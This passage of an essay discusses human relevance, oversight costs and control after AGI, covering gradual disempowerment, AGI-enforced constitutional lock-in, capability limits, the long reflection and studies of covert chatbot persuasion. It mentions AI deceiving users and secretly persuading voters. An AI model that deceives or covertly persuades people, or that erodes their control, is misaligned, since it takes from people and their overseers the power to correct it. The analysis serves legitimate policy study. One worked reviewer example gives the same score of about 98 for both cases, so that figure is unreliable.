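Poor countries cannot wait that long. For about 75 years they have grown faster than rich ones on average, by bringing in equipment and methods that made their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up growth to slow or stop when machines can replace those workers. A rich country could guarantee its citizens a minimum on its own, but a country with little capital would have little to tax. Guaranteeing a minimum to everyone in the world would therefore depend on payments from rich countries. These might cost rich countries only a small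 part of their output, but nobody could force them to pay.

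## Human relevance and the use of more capable AI

Suppose rich countries did make those payments and everyone on Earth had plenty. People could still live like well-kept pets, with no influence over events and nothing to do that mattered. The goal of human relevance rules this out. It has four parts:

- Being needed for production: the economy would produce noticeably less without human work.
- Authority: humans make the important decisions, or can overrule whoever does.
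- Leverage: powerful people and institutions pay a price if they ignore everyone else.
- Purpose: people have things to do that matter.

Someone can have one part of human relevance without the others. A slave can do essential work but has no authority. A pensioner does no paid work, but she can vote, and her grandchildren may give her all the purpose she wants.

Carlsmith's distinction between labour, the values that direct it and the things people value helps explain why. AI could do all the work in an economy that humans direct and that exists for their benefit, like the guard whom parents hire in his example. People could therefore lose their role as workers without losing the other parts of relevance. But many people now get some of all four parts from their jobs, because workers can strike and often take pride in what they do. Without jobs, they would need other sources of authority,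 leverage and purpose.

### The cost of human approval

Suppose a company uses AI to develop a drug, and some steps have to wait for a human's approval. The steps follow one another, and each would take a human equally long. Call the time humans would need for the whole job 1. If a share *h* of the steps waits for a human, those steps still take *h*. AI does the rest *k* times faster, which takes (1 − *h*)/*k*. The job as a whole therefore speeds up by a factor of

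1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

If 1% of a company's work needs a human and AI does the rest 1,000 times faster, the company works about 91 times faster overall. A job that would take humans 1,000 days takes the company about 11 days, ten of which it spends waiting for people, while a rival that uses only AI finishes in one day.

Faster AI hardly helps the careful company, because with *h* at 1% the speed-up can never exceed a factor of 100. To stay at least half as fast as its rival, the company could let humans approve only about one step in 1,000. If AI became a million times faster than people, that share would fall to one step in a million.

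The formula overstates the delay when work can continue during a review. People can check a sample of decisions afterwards, or let AI go ahead with steps that are easy to undo. They can also approve goals and rules instead of individual steps, which keeps them in control of the direction but not the details. A legislature that spends six months on a law causes one delay, however many decisions the law then governs.

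A delay also matters less if all competitors accept it. If the law requires the same approvals from every drug company, none of them loses business to a less careful rival, though patients wait longer for the drug. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect that without such a law, companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall so far behind that some can no longer compete. They expect states to face similar pressure from each other.

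Outsiders can't easily tell how far this has gone inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee what AI agents do.

### Whether humans improve the decisions

The delay might be worth it if human reviewers improved decisions. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect and combine results from 420 papers about people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, the teams scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Results varied greatly between experiments, and the agents may have misread some papers. However, the same researchers found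 a similar pattern in 2024 in experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI.

Whether a human-AI team outperforms its stronger member working alone depends on which member is stronger. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), teams in the 2024 data outperformed the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was stronger, and underperformed the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

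Even a good reviewer can make the results less accurate once an AI is capable enough. Suppose a reviewer corrects every mistake an AI makes but also overturns 2% of its correct answers. She raises the score to about 98 out of 100 if the AI gets 90 answers right, but lowers it to about 98 if the AI gets 99 right.

Real reviewers also miss things. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked 101 American doctors to write treatment plans for cases based on real consultations. Doctors did better when they could consult GPT-5.4 than when they had only conventional resources, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. They often left out the AI's good suggestions. If they had included these, their plans would have beaten the AI's, so the doctors evidently knew things missing from the AI's plans.

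Other attempts to combine people and AI have gained little. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI outperformed humans by an average of 19 percentage points, and the best ways of combining them improved on AI alone by at most 0.3 points. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that averaging in the best human forecaster's predictions did not improve the best model's predictions about new ventures.

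There are exceptions. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who ordered stock with a language model's help did about 10% better than either people or the model alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people averaged 55.5% alone, but with GPT-4o's help they beat the model's own score of 71%. GPT-4o is an old model, and people may have less to add to a stronger one. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that teams did better when humans and AI handled different parts of a task, though they warn that this doesn't prove the division of work was the cause.

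Most of this research measures how well people perform a task that someone else has set. It is good evidence against making people check every answer from a stronger AI, but weak evidence against letting them choose the aims. For example, a patient who prefers a shorter life at home to a longer one in hospital isn't making a less accurate decision. Human checks may also be worth a small loss of accuracy if they sometimes catch an AI deliberately deceiving its users, a benefit that ordinary performance tests aren't designed to measure.

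### Limits on how capable AI becomes

If people can't supervise AI far more capable than they are, they could decide not to build it. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

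Before passing each limit, an AI company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where that limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

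OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If a model has a perplexity of eight, its predictions of the next piece of text are about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that perplexity does not measure.

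There is evidence for the first of these objections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and the far more capable GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set at GPT-4's level would have prevented very little of that progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that models anyone can download have improved about half as fast at a fixed perplexity as they have overall. Ivanov is not sure whether the same is true of the leading companies' models, but if it is, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

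According to Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, OpenAI is concerned with how much smarter than people AI becomes, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries more about how fast it advances. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable. The wait gives researchers some time to study the model but doesn't limit how capable AI can become, so AI could still far surpass people.

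Even with a better measure than perplexity, the main difficulty would remain that a limit protects human authority only if every company and country that could exceed it respects it, and enforcing that would require another powerful authority. The limit would also delay whatever cures and wealth more capable AI could bring. And it would do little to keep people necessary for production, because AI no smarter than a good engineer could still run in millions of copies and work day and night.

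Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks people may have no better choice than to hand control to AI. The only alternative he knows of that doesn't seem at least as likely to end badly is not to build superintelligence at all. Even if he is right, human authority and superintelligence are not incompatible by definition. A superintelligence could in principle obey people, and someone might yet find a way to make sure that it does.

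### How people could lose their leverage

Authority on paper is worth little if the powerful have no reason to respect it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose their influence without any sudden seizure of power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can function without human work and thought.
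3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something that harms people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against laws that would protect them.
6. People eventually become unable to command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

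No AI has to rebel for this to happen. Each one could do exactly what its owner asked.

People might not notice the early stages of disempowerment because they could be getting richer. Suppose humans at first direct all economic activity, and the part they direct grows by 3% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. After 50 years, people direct more than four times as much as they did at the start, but their share has fallen below 4%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It is compatible with abundance but not with human relevance. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people can't meet their basic needs.

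Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, put more emphasis on what powerful people would want. They expect large companies to stop hiring junior staff once AI does entry-level work more cheaply, then to lay off one layer of staff after another, until some boards replace even the chief executive. Talent no longer helps anyone rise from a poor background, because owning capital and controlling AI matter far more. Governments and companies then have little reason to invest in ordinary people.

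The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse. A government funded by oil revenue doesn't depend on taxing a productive public, so it gains less from educating people or listening to them. Drago and Laine expect AI to put every government in this position.

Oil wealth does not always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil, and its government still serves its citizens well, so good institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway still needs people to run its hospitals, police and army. No country has yet tested whether good institutions would last if the government did not need people for any of this work.

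The guaranteed minimum that secures abundance could make this problem worse. If a government taxes AI companies and sends everyone a monthly payment, citizens rely on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people protect themselves from the economy by relying more on the state. Giving people shares they own outright would make them a little more independent, though a government that didn't need them could still confiscate the shares.

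### Free choices that add up to a loss

One objection is that people would see this coming. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and people could interrupt it. If AI advisers were faithful to their users, they could warn everyone years in advance and help them agree on what to do.

A warning may not be enough. Suppose 100 companies are each deciding whether to let AI manage them. A company that does so gains 5, but it also slightly weakens the public's control over the economy, so the owners of each of the 100 companies, including its own, lose 0.1. Each company therefore gains 4.9 by handing over its management, whatever the others do. If they all do it, each gains 5 and loses 10. All the owners would have preferred that nobody did it, even though each chose freely and judged their own interests correctly.

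A faithful adviser who considered only one company would recommend handing its management to AI, but a wiser one would suggest that all the companies agree not to. AI agents could negotiate such an agreement quickly, but it would last only if someone could impose a penalty of more than 4.9 on any company that broke it. It would also be harder to reach if some owners were better off when every company switched. An owner who gained 20 from AI management would still be 10 better off after everyone had switched, so the others would have to outvote her or pay her to sign.

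Good advice therefore helps most while people can still pass and enforce laws. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would act in time, because companies that gain from automation could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

People may also lose the ability to change their minds about relying on AI. A student who expects AI to be better than any doctor by the time she qualifies has good reason not to study medicine. If enough students reason this way, few doctors will be left who can tell whether the AI is making mistakes.

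The simplest remedy, forbidding people to delegate decisions to AI, would take away a lot of freedom. It would be hard to justify stopping a sick person from following an AI's medical advice if that were the best available. A narrower rule could reserve a few collective powers for humans, such as electing governments, making laws, commanding the police and army, and changing the instructions that the most powerful AI systems follow. People could delegate almost everything else. The rule would be less effective if politicians signed whatever their AI advisers drafted, so they would need enough time and independent advice to be able to refuse.

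Governments could check whether people are losing influence by tracking how many major business decisions AI makes and how much of the economy's output it produces. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures like these, but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss.

### Purpose when nobody needs help

People with secure rights and incomes might still have nothing worthwhile to do. Making them feel useful would not solve this. Nozick imagined an experience machine that could make you believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were.

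Their refusal may partly reflect a preference for whatever they are used to. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, many chose to stay. This weakens Nozick's argument but doesn't refute it, since many others chose to leave. Someone who cares about reality would object in the same way to a job that an AI invented to keep them happy and that made no difference to anyone.

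In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom argues that leisure, like work, could lose its point. People exercise partly to stay healthy, but a drug might do that better. They browse in shops to find things they like, but software might predict their tastes better than they can. A machine might even comfort and teach children more skilfully than their parents could. With good enough technology, people's own effort would hardly ever be the best way to get what they want, unless they wanted the effort itself.

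People who play games already give up easier ways of reaching a goal. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but that would not be golf. Suits argued that in a utopia where nobody had to work, people would spend their lives playing games. Some might build houses or do science for the challenge, even though machines could provide the house or the answer at once.

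Chess suggests that people can enjoy an activity that machines do far better. Computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, and millions of people still play. But most of those players also have jobs, families or studies, so the example of chess doesn't show that games would be enough to fill a life. Suits himself worried that many people would find their lives worthless if they came to believe they were only playing games.

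Some purposes are more than games because someone else cares who carries them out. A girl may want her father to watch her school play, and a robot with better eyesight would not satisfy her. Bostrom also mentions traditions, which count as continuing only if the right people take part. Friendship, family, religion and shared customs could therefore give people real purposes in a very rich world, as long as they still wanted each other's company, which they might want less if AI companions were always patient and charming.

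One kind of purpose is incompatible with abundance. If everyone has plenty to eat, nobody can give their life meaning by feeding the hungry. But it would be perverse to keep people hungry for the sake of those who want to feed them. Someone who devotes their life to ending hunger presumably hopes to succeed, even though they would then have to find another purpose.

### Goods that depend on rank

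Even people with wealth, rights and a purpose will compete for positional goods, whose value depends on how one compares with others. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). A degree from the most selective university, the best view in town and the title of world champion are partly or wholly positional.

Abundance can't create more of the goods that are one of a kind. Suppose Kofi and Lena both want the only house on a headland, and each would spend whatever it took to get it. He can pay $1 million and she can pay $6 million, so she gets it for slightly more than $1 million. If both become ten times richer, she still gets it, and only the price changes, to slightly more than $10 million.

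Competition for rank can also use up the time and money that abundance was supposed to free. Parents who hire a superhuman tutor for their child may push other parents into hiring a better one, though the number of places at the top university stays the same. A tax on such spending could reduce some of this waste without changing anyone's rank, but it would restrict what parents may do for their children.

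A society can, however, create more things to be good at. If 100 people all care about the same contest, only one can win, but if they divide into 20 groups that care about different contests, 20 can. This supports pluralism, but only if people care more about their own group's respect than about wider fame. Another way to give everyone high status would be to create digital minds that admire them. If those minds had no experiences, their admiration would be as hollow as admiration in Nozick's experience machine. If they did have experiences, the objection would be that they had been created only to admire someone else.

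Influence over a shared decision is positional too. If digital minds got 90% of the votes on how to use the galaxy, humans would have 10%, however rich both groups were.

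## Stability and openness to correction

Most arrangements for a world after AGI protect people only if they are hard to overturn. This applies to a lasting share of the votes for humans, a right to leave one's community, a treaty that divides the stars and a guaranteed income. But whoever writes the rules may be wrong. In an interview that Stocker discusses in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was far ahead of his time on many issues but still defended slavery. A permanent constitution written by Aristotle might have kept slavery in place.

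Ideally, rules would be easy to improve and hard to damage. This is difficult because the number of votes for a change does not show whether it is an improvement or a takeover, and people who want to abolish elections will present their abolition as a reform.

### How AGI could make institutions last

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of society as locked in from a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change. For example, a society that could never escape a cycle of booms and slumps would be locked in.

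In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill summarises their account of how a dominant power could preserve a constitution indefinitely:

1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It makes all military and police AIs obey the constitution, and consult this AGI when the text is unclear.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
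4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of asking the Supreme Court. Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify what the other's AIs would do.

Copying is much more reliable than human tradition. Suppose each stored copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage each year, independently of the others, and engineers repair damaged copies to match the majority. With five copies, the chance of damage to most of them in the same year is about 1 in 100 million, or about 1% over a million years. With nine copies, the risk over a million years is about 1 in 8 million.

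Past regimes also fell for reasons unrelated to forgetting their goals. MacAskill argues that new technology could remove many of those reasons.

| What has changed societies | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Life extension, or rulers who become digital minds |
| Children reject their parents' values | Parents and governments choose the preferences of new minds |
| People change their minds | People alter themselves so that no evidence can shake a belief |
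| Inventions upset the balance of power | Society has already discovered nearly everything |
| Rivals compete or invade | One power dominates, or defence is so easy that nobody can conquer anyone |

In MacAskill's example, a Stalin who could upload his mind might have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

A regime would not need all these technologies at the start. If it could secure itself for 10 years, it could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the chance stays at 10% in every period, the regime will probably have fallen by the end of the seventh, 1,270 years after it began.

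Sceptics reply that the effects of almost everything people do have faded over time. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. The analogy shows that the future could become fixed after a turbulent past, but not that it will. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of the blog's own case and calls the main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

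The method also assumes that developers can give an AGI exactly the goal they intend. If they fail, the copies and checks will preserve the mistaken goal instead. MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, and he expects the variance in how good the future could be to fall by only about a third this century.

### The long reflection

One response to the prospect of permanent decisions is to delay them. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a low and stable level, then spend a long time working out what it wants, and only then act on the answer. Ord calls the middle stage the long reflection. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which would be only 0.001% of humanity's future if it lasts a billion years.

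Viatopia, MacAskill's waystation to a near-best future, is a more general idea than the long reflection, which Forethought treats as one form it could take. Forethought compares the strategy to that of a teenager who has no idea what career to choose but knows that a good education will keep many careers possible. People could keep options open without stopping everything else. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests that major treaties on space and digital minds should need periodic renewal, and that governments should temporarily ban the acquisition of resources in space.

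Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill as saying that if some values will inevitably be locked in, he wants them to be open-minded and "morally exploratory". An earlier post in the series, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that he and his movement have claimed the authority to legislate for humanity without its consent. Everyone who drafts a constitution for future generations has this problem, but it is much worse if those generations will be unable to repeal the constitution.

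### Deciding before reflecting

Stocker's main objection is that before the reflection could begin, people would have to decide some of the questions it was meant to settle. Nobody can reflect for thousands of years while a nuclear war might happen at any time, but ending that risk might take a world government or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Whether to create either is one of those questions. So is whether to extend human lives so that people see the end of the debate, or enhance their minds so that they argue better. The philosophers might then defend whatever had made their society possible, as Aristotle defended slavery.

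In Forethought's example of a "Strong World Government", terrorists can make weapons that could kill everyone, and a world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce diversity and increase control over citizens, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If a future with neither extinction nor a world government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it.

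This example assumes that the loss is permanent. Suppose instead that citizens could dissolve the government once the danger had passed, and that a century of lost freedom is negligible next to the whole future. If they had a 10% chance of failing to dissolve it, the expected loss would be 0.5, so creating the government would be worthwhile. At a 20% chance, the expected loss would equal the benefit. How easily people can reverse a safety measure may therefore matter as much as how well it works.

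Many safety measures, such as better air filters and checks on orders for dangerous DNA, are fairly easy to reverse and do not commit anyone to a view about the meaning of life. Ord also hopes to avoid a single world state, and guesses that the bare minimum of binding international rules would be safer. But the guardian argument applies to any body strong enough to stop every takeover, because citizens may be unable to dismiss such a body. Stocker's objection therefore succeeds against a plan that postpones all dangerous choices until after the reflection. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the criticism that reducing risk and keeping options open conflict so often that treating them as separate stages may make no sense. People can still prefer the safety measures that are easiest to undo.

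Stocker considers whether computers could finish the reflection in days, which would make it much easier to protect. The idea resembles Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. But people would still have to survive until they had built the computers.

### A pause that might never end

Hanson thinks the long reflection would need a far more intrusive government than Ord admits. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* on Overcoming Bias, he argues that many small choices about work, families and technology add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard for society to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require much more control than preventing a few disasters.

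He also fears that it would never end. People who grew up in a static world of debate might come to see that world as ideal, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block the change. Ada would have a strong reason to join that group because she wants to preserve Earth.

Defenders can reply that a reflection doesn't have to stop all change. Languages, fashions and most laws could go on changing as long as nobody claimed a galaxy or made a belief unshakeable. A different voting rule could also remove the veto. If the pause ended on a fixed date unless 60% of people voted to extend it, Ada's group would need that majority to keep it going. But this rule would also let impatient people end the pause early. Stocker notes that whoever settles the galaxy first may gain so much that they would rather break the agreement than wait, and the more people expect this, the less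 reason anyone has to hold back.

Another worry is that a sheltered society would think badly. *the long reflection as the great stagnation*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that false beliefs lead to failure in war, trade and engineering, and that without these pressures, ideas would spread because they were fun to believe or socially useful. Japan shut out most of the world for over two centuries, and the author knows of no great advance that resulted. The essay adds that engineering rewards careful thinking, which is also useful in moral philosophy, and concludes that people should reflect while they grow richer and settle other galaxies.

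This is a good argument against halting science and trade, but a much weaker one for settling space at once, because if star systems are easy to defend, the first owners may keep them forever. Growth within the solar system would provide plenty of contact with reality and leave the ownership of other stars undecided.

### Can a rule forbid permanent rules?

A simpler safeguard would be a rule that no rule may be permanent. Such a rule could consistently either apply to itself or exempt itself, but both versions have a weakness. If it applies to itself, it gives weak protection, because a later generation can repeal it and then make other rules permanent. If it exempts itself, it is permanent, and nobody can correct it if it turns out to be a mistake.

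The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross found a related puzzle in constitutional law. Suppose a constitution allows amendments only by procedure P, and people use P to replace it with procedure Q. The new clause gets its authority from the old one but contradicts it, because the old clause allows amendments only by P and the new one only by Q. Ross argued in 1969 that a valid inference cannot lead from a premise to its contradiction. He concluded that legal systems rely on an unwritten rule that nobody can amend by legal means. The rule is to obey the authority that the amendment clause sets up until that authority names a successor, and then to obey the successor.

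Countries amend their amendment clauses anyway. In 1953 Danish voters adopted a new constitution under a clause that required support from 45% of the electorate, and the new constitution lowered that threshold to 40%. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), the philosopher Peter Suber argued that such changes become law because officials and citizens accept them, even if they can't be derived logically from the old rules. Reading the old clause as valid only until it is replaced also avoids the contradiction.

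An AGI that enforces the constitution would make this a practical problem, because its designers must decide whether it enforces the original text or the text as amended. If it enforces the original, it will keep doing so even if everyone accepts a change. If it follows amendments, Ross's unwritten rule becomes part of the AI's training, and the designers must also decide whether anyone may change that training.

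Rules can be entrenched to different degrees, from those that any majority can repeal to those that nobody can. The US Constitution prohibited amendments against the slave trade until 1808, so even a temporary ban on correction can protect something terrible. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, though lawyers have debated whether parliament could first delete that ban. So far, people have always been able to overthrow a constitution they could not amend, but an AGI with an army might make that impossible.

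### Choosing an amendment threshold

Suppose every ten years, a would-be ruler proposes an amendment to hold power forever, and reformers propose one to correct a grave moral mistake. Support averages 45% for the takeover and 60% for the correction. Support for each varies from vote to vote along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of results are within 10 points of the average. The table gives the risks over a century, with ten votes on each amendment.

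| Support needed | Chance that a takeover passes | Chance that the mistake survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | Under 0.1% |
| 60% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 67% | 13% | 6% |
| 75% | 1.3% | 50% |
| 90% | Under 0.1% | 99% |

The sum of the two risks is lowest at a threshold of about two-thirds, so that threshold is best if both outcomes are equally bad. A higher threshold is better if a takeover would be permanent while reformers could try again in the next century. But if the mistake is the mistreatment of billions of digital minds, every century of delay is terrible too.

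Requiring a second vote ten years later can reduce both risks. Suppose an amendment needs 60% of the vote both times, which allows five attempts a century. If a leader's popularity is unrelated to what it was ten years before, and a correction that passes once has a 90% chance of passing again, the chance of a takeover is about 2% and the chance that the mistake survives is about 5%.

Society can also protect some rules more than others. The strongest protection should go to rules that help people notice and fix mistakes, such as those guaranteeing free speech, elections and the right to leave. Other rules could expire unless voters renewed them. Even the list of protected rules could contain errors, since giving every mind an equal vote may become dangerous once minds can copy themselves.

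If a generation designs its successors to love the constitution, a correction would never win enough votes, whatever the threshold. Holding two votes is also better than holding one only if good arguments outlast a leader's charm.

### Debate when AI persuades well

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether a thousand years of reflection might undo lucky moral progress if such progress is a random walk. MacAskill replied that moral progress isn't random, because good arguments have some influence on what people believe. He admitted that this influence is weak and that AI might overwhelm it.

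The best evidence on how well AI persuades comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text. A control group chatted about something neutral. The researchers paid the human persuaders well and let the debaters among them choose the issues and prepare for weeks.

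| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. That restriction cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

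The most worrying result for the correction of mistakes is that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Whether people thought they had been lied to was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. If only one side of a debate had AI this persuasive, it could win with a worse case. If both sides had equally good AI, neither would gain an advantage from it, but these results give little reason to think that the truthful side would win.

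Among the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again, typically ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A second vote after ten years would therefore protect a constitution fairly well against a single burst of persuasion, but not against an AI that keeps talking to voters until then.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion that lasts longer and is meant to go unnoticed. They recruited registered voters from three US states to use a custom chatbot. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive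 conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical yes-or-no vote, these effects would equal about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the first is too small to distinguish from zero. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The few mentions only partly explain the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did see the chatbot's arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

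This is reassuring about the risk of a company secretly changing its chatbot's instructions for a few weeks before an election, although even one point could decide a close race. It is less reassuring about AI that people confide in for decades, because Velez and colleagues tested one issue, told the chatbot to be restrained, and did not train it to be more persuasive. Their participants could also go back to other chatbots when the study ended.

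Hidden persuasion leaves evidence, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Outsiders can ask a chatbot the same questions every month and check whether its answers begin to favour one side. This protects voters only while independent testers are free to publish their findings and people can switch to another supplier. A government that provided its country's only AI could prevent both, and could use the AI to argue privately with each voter against every proposed amendment for as long as it liked.
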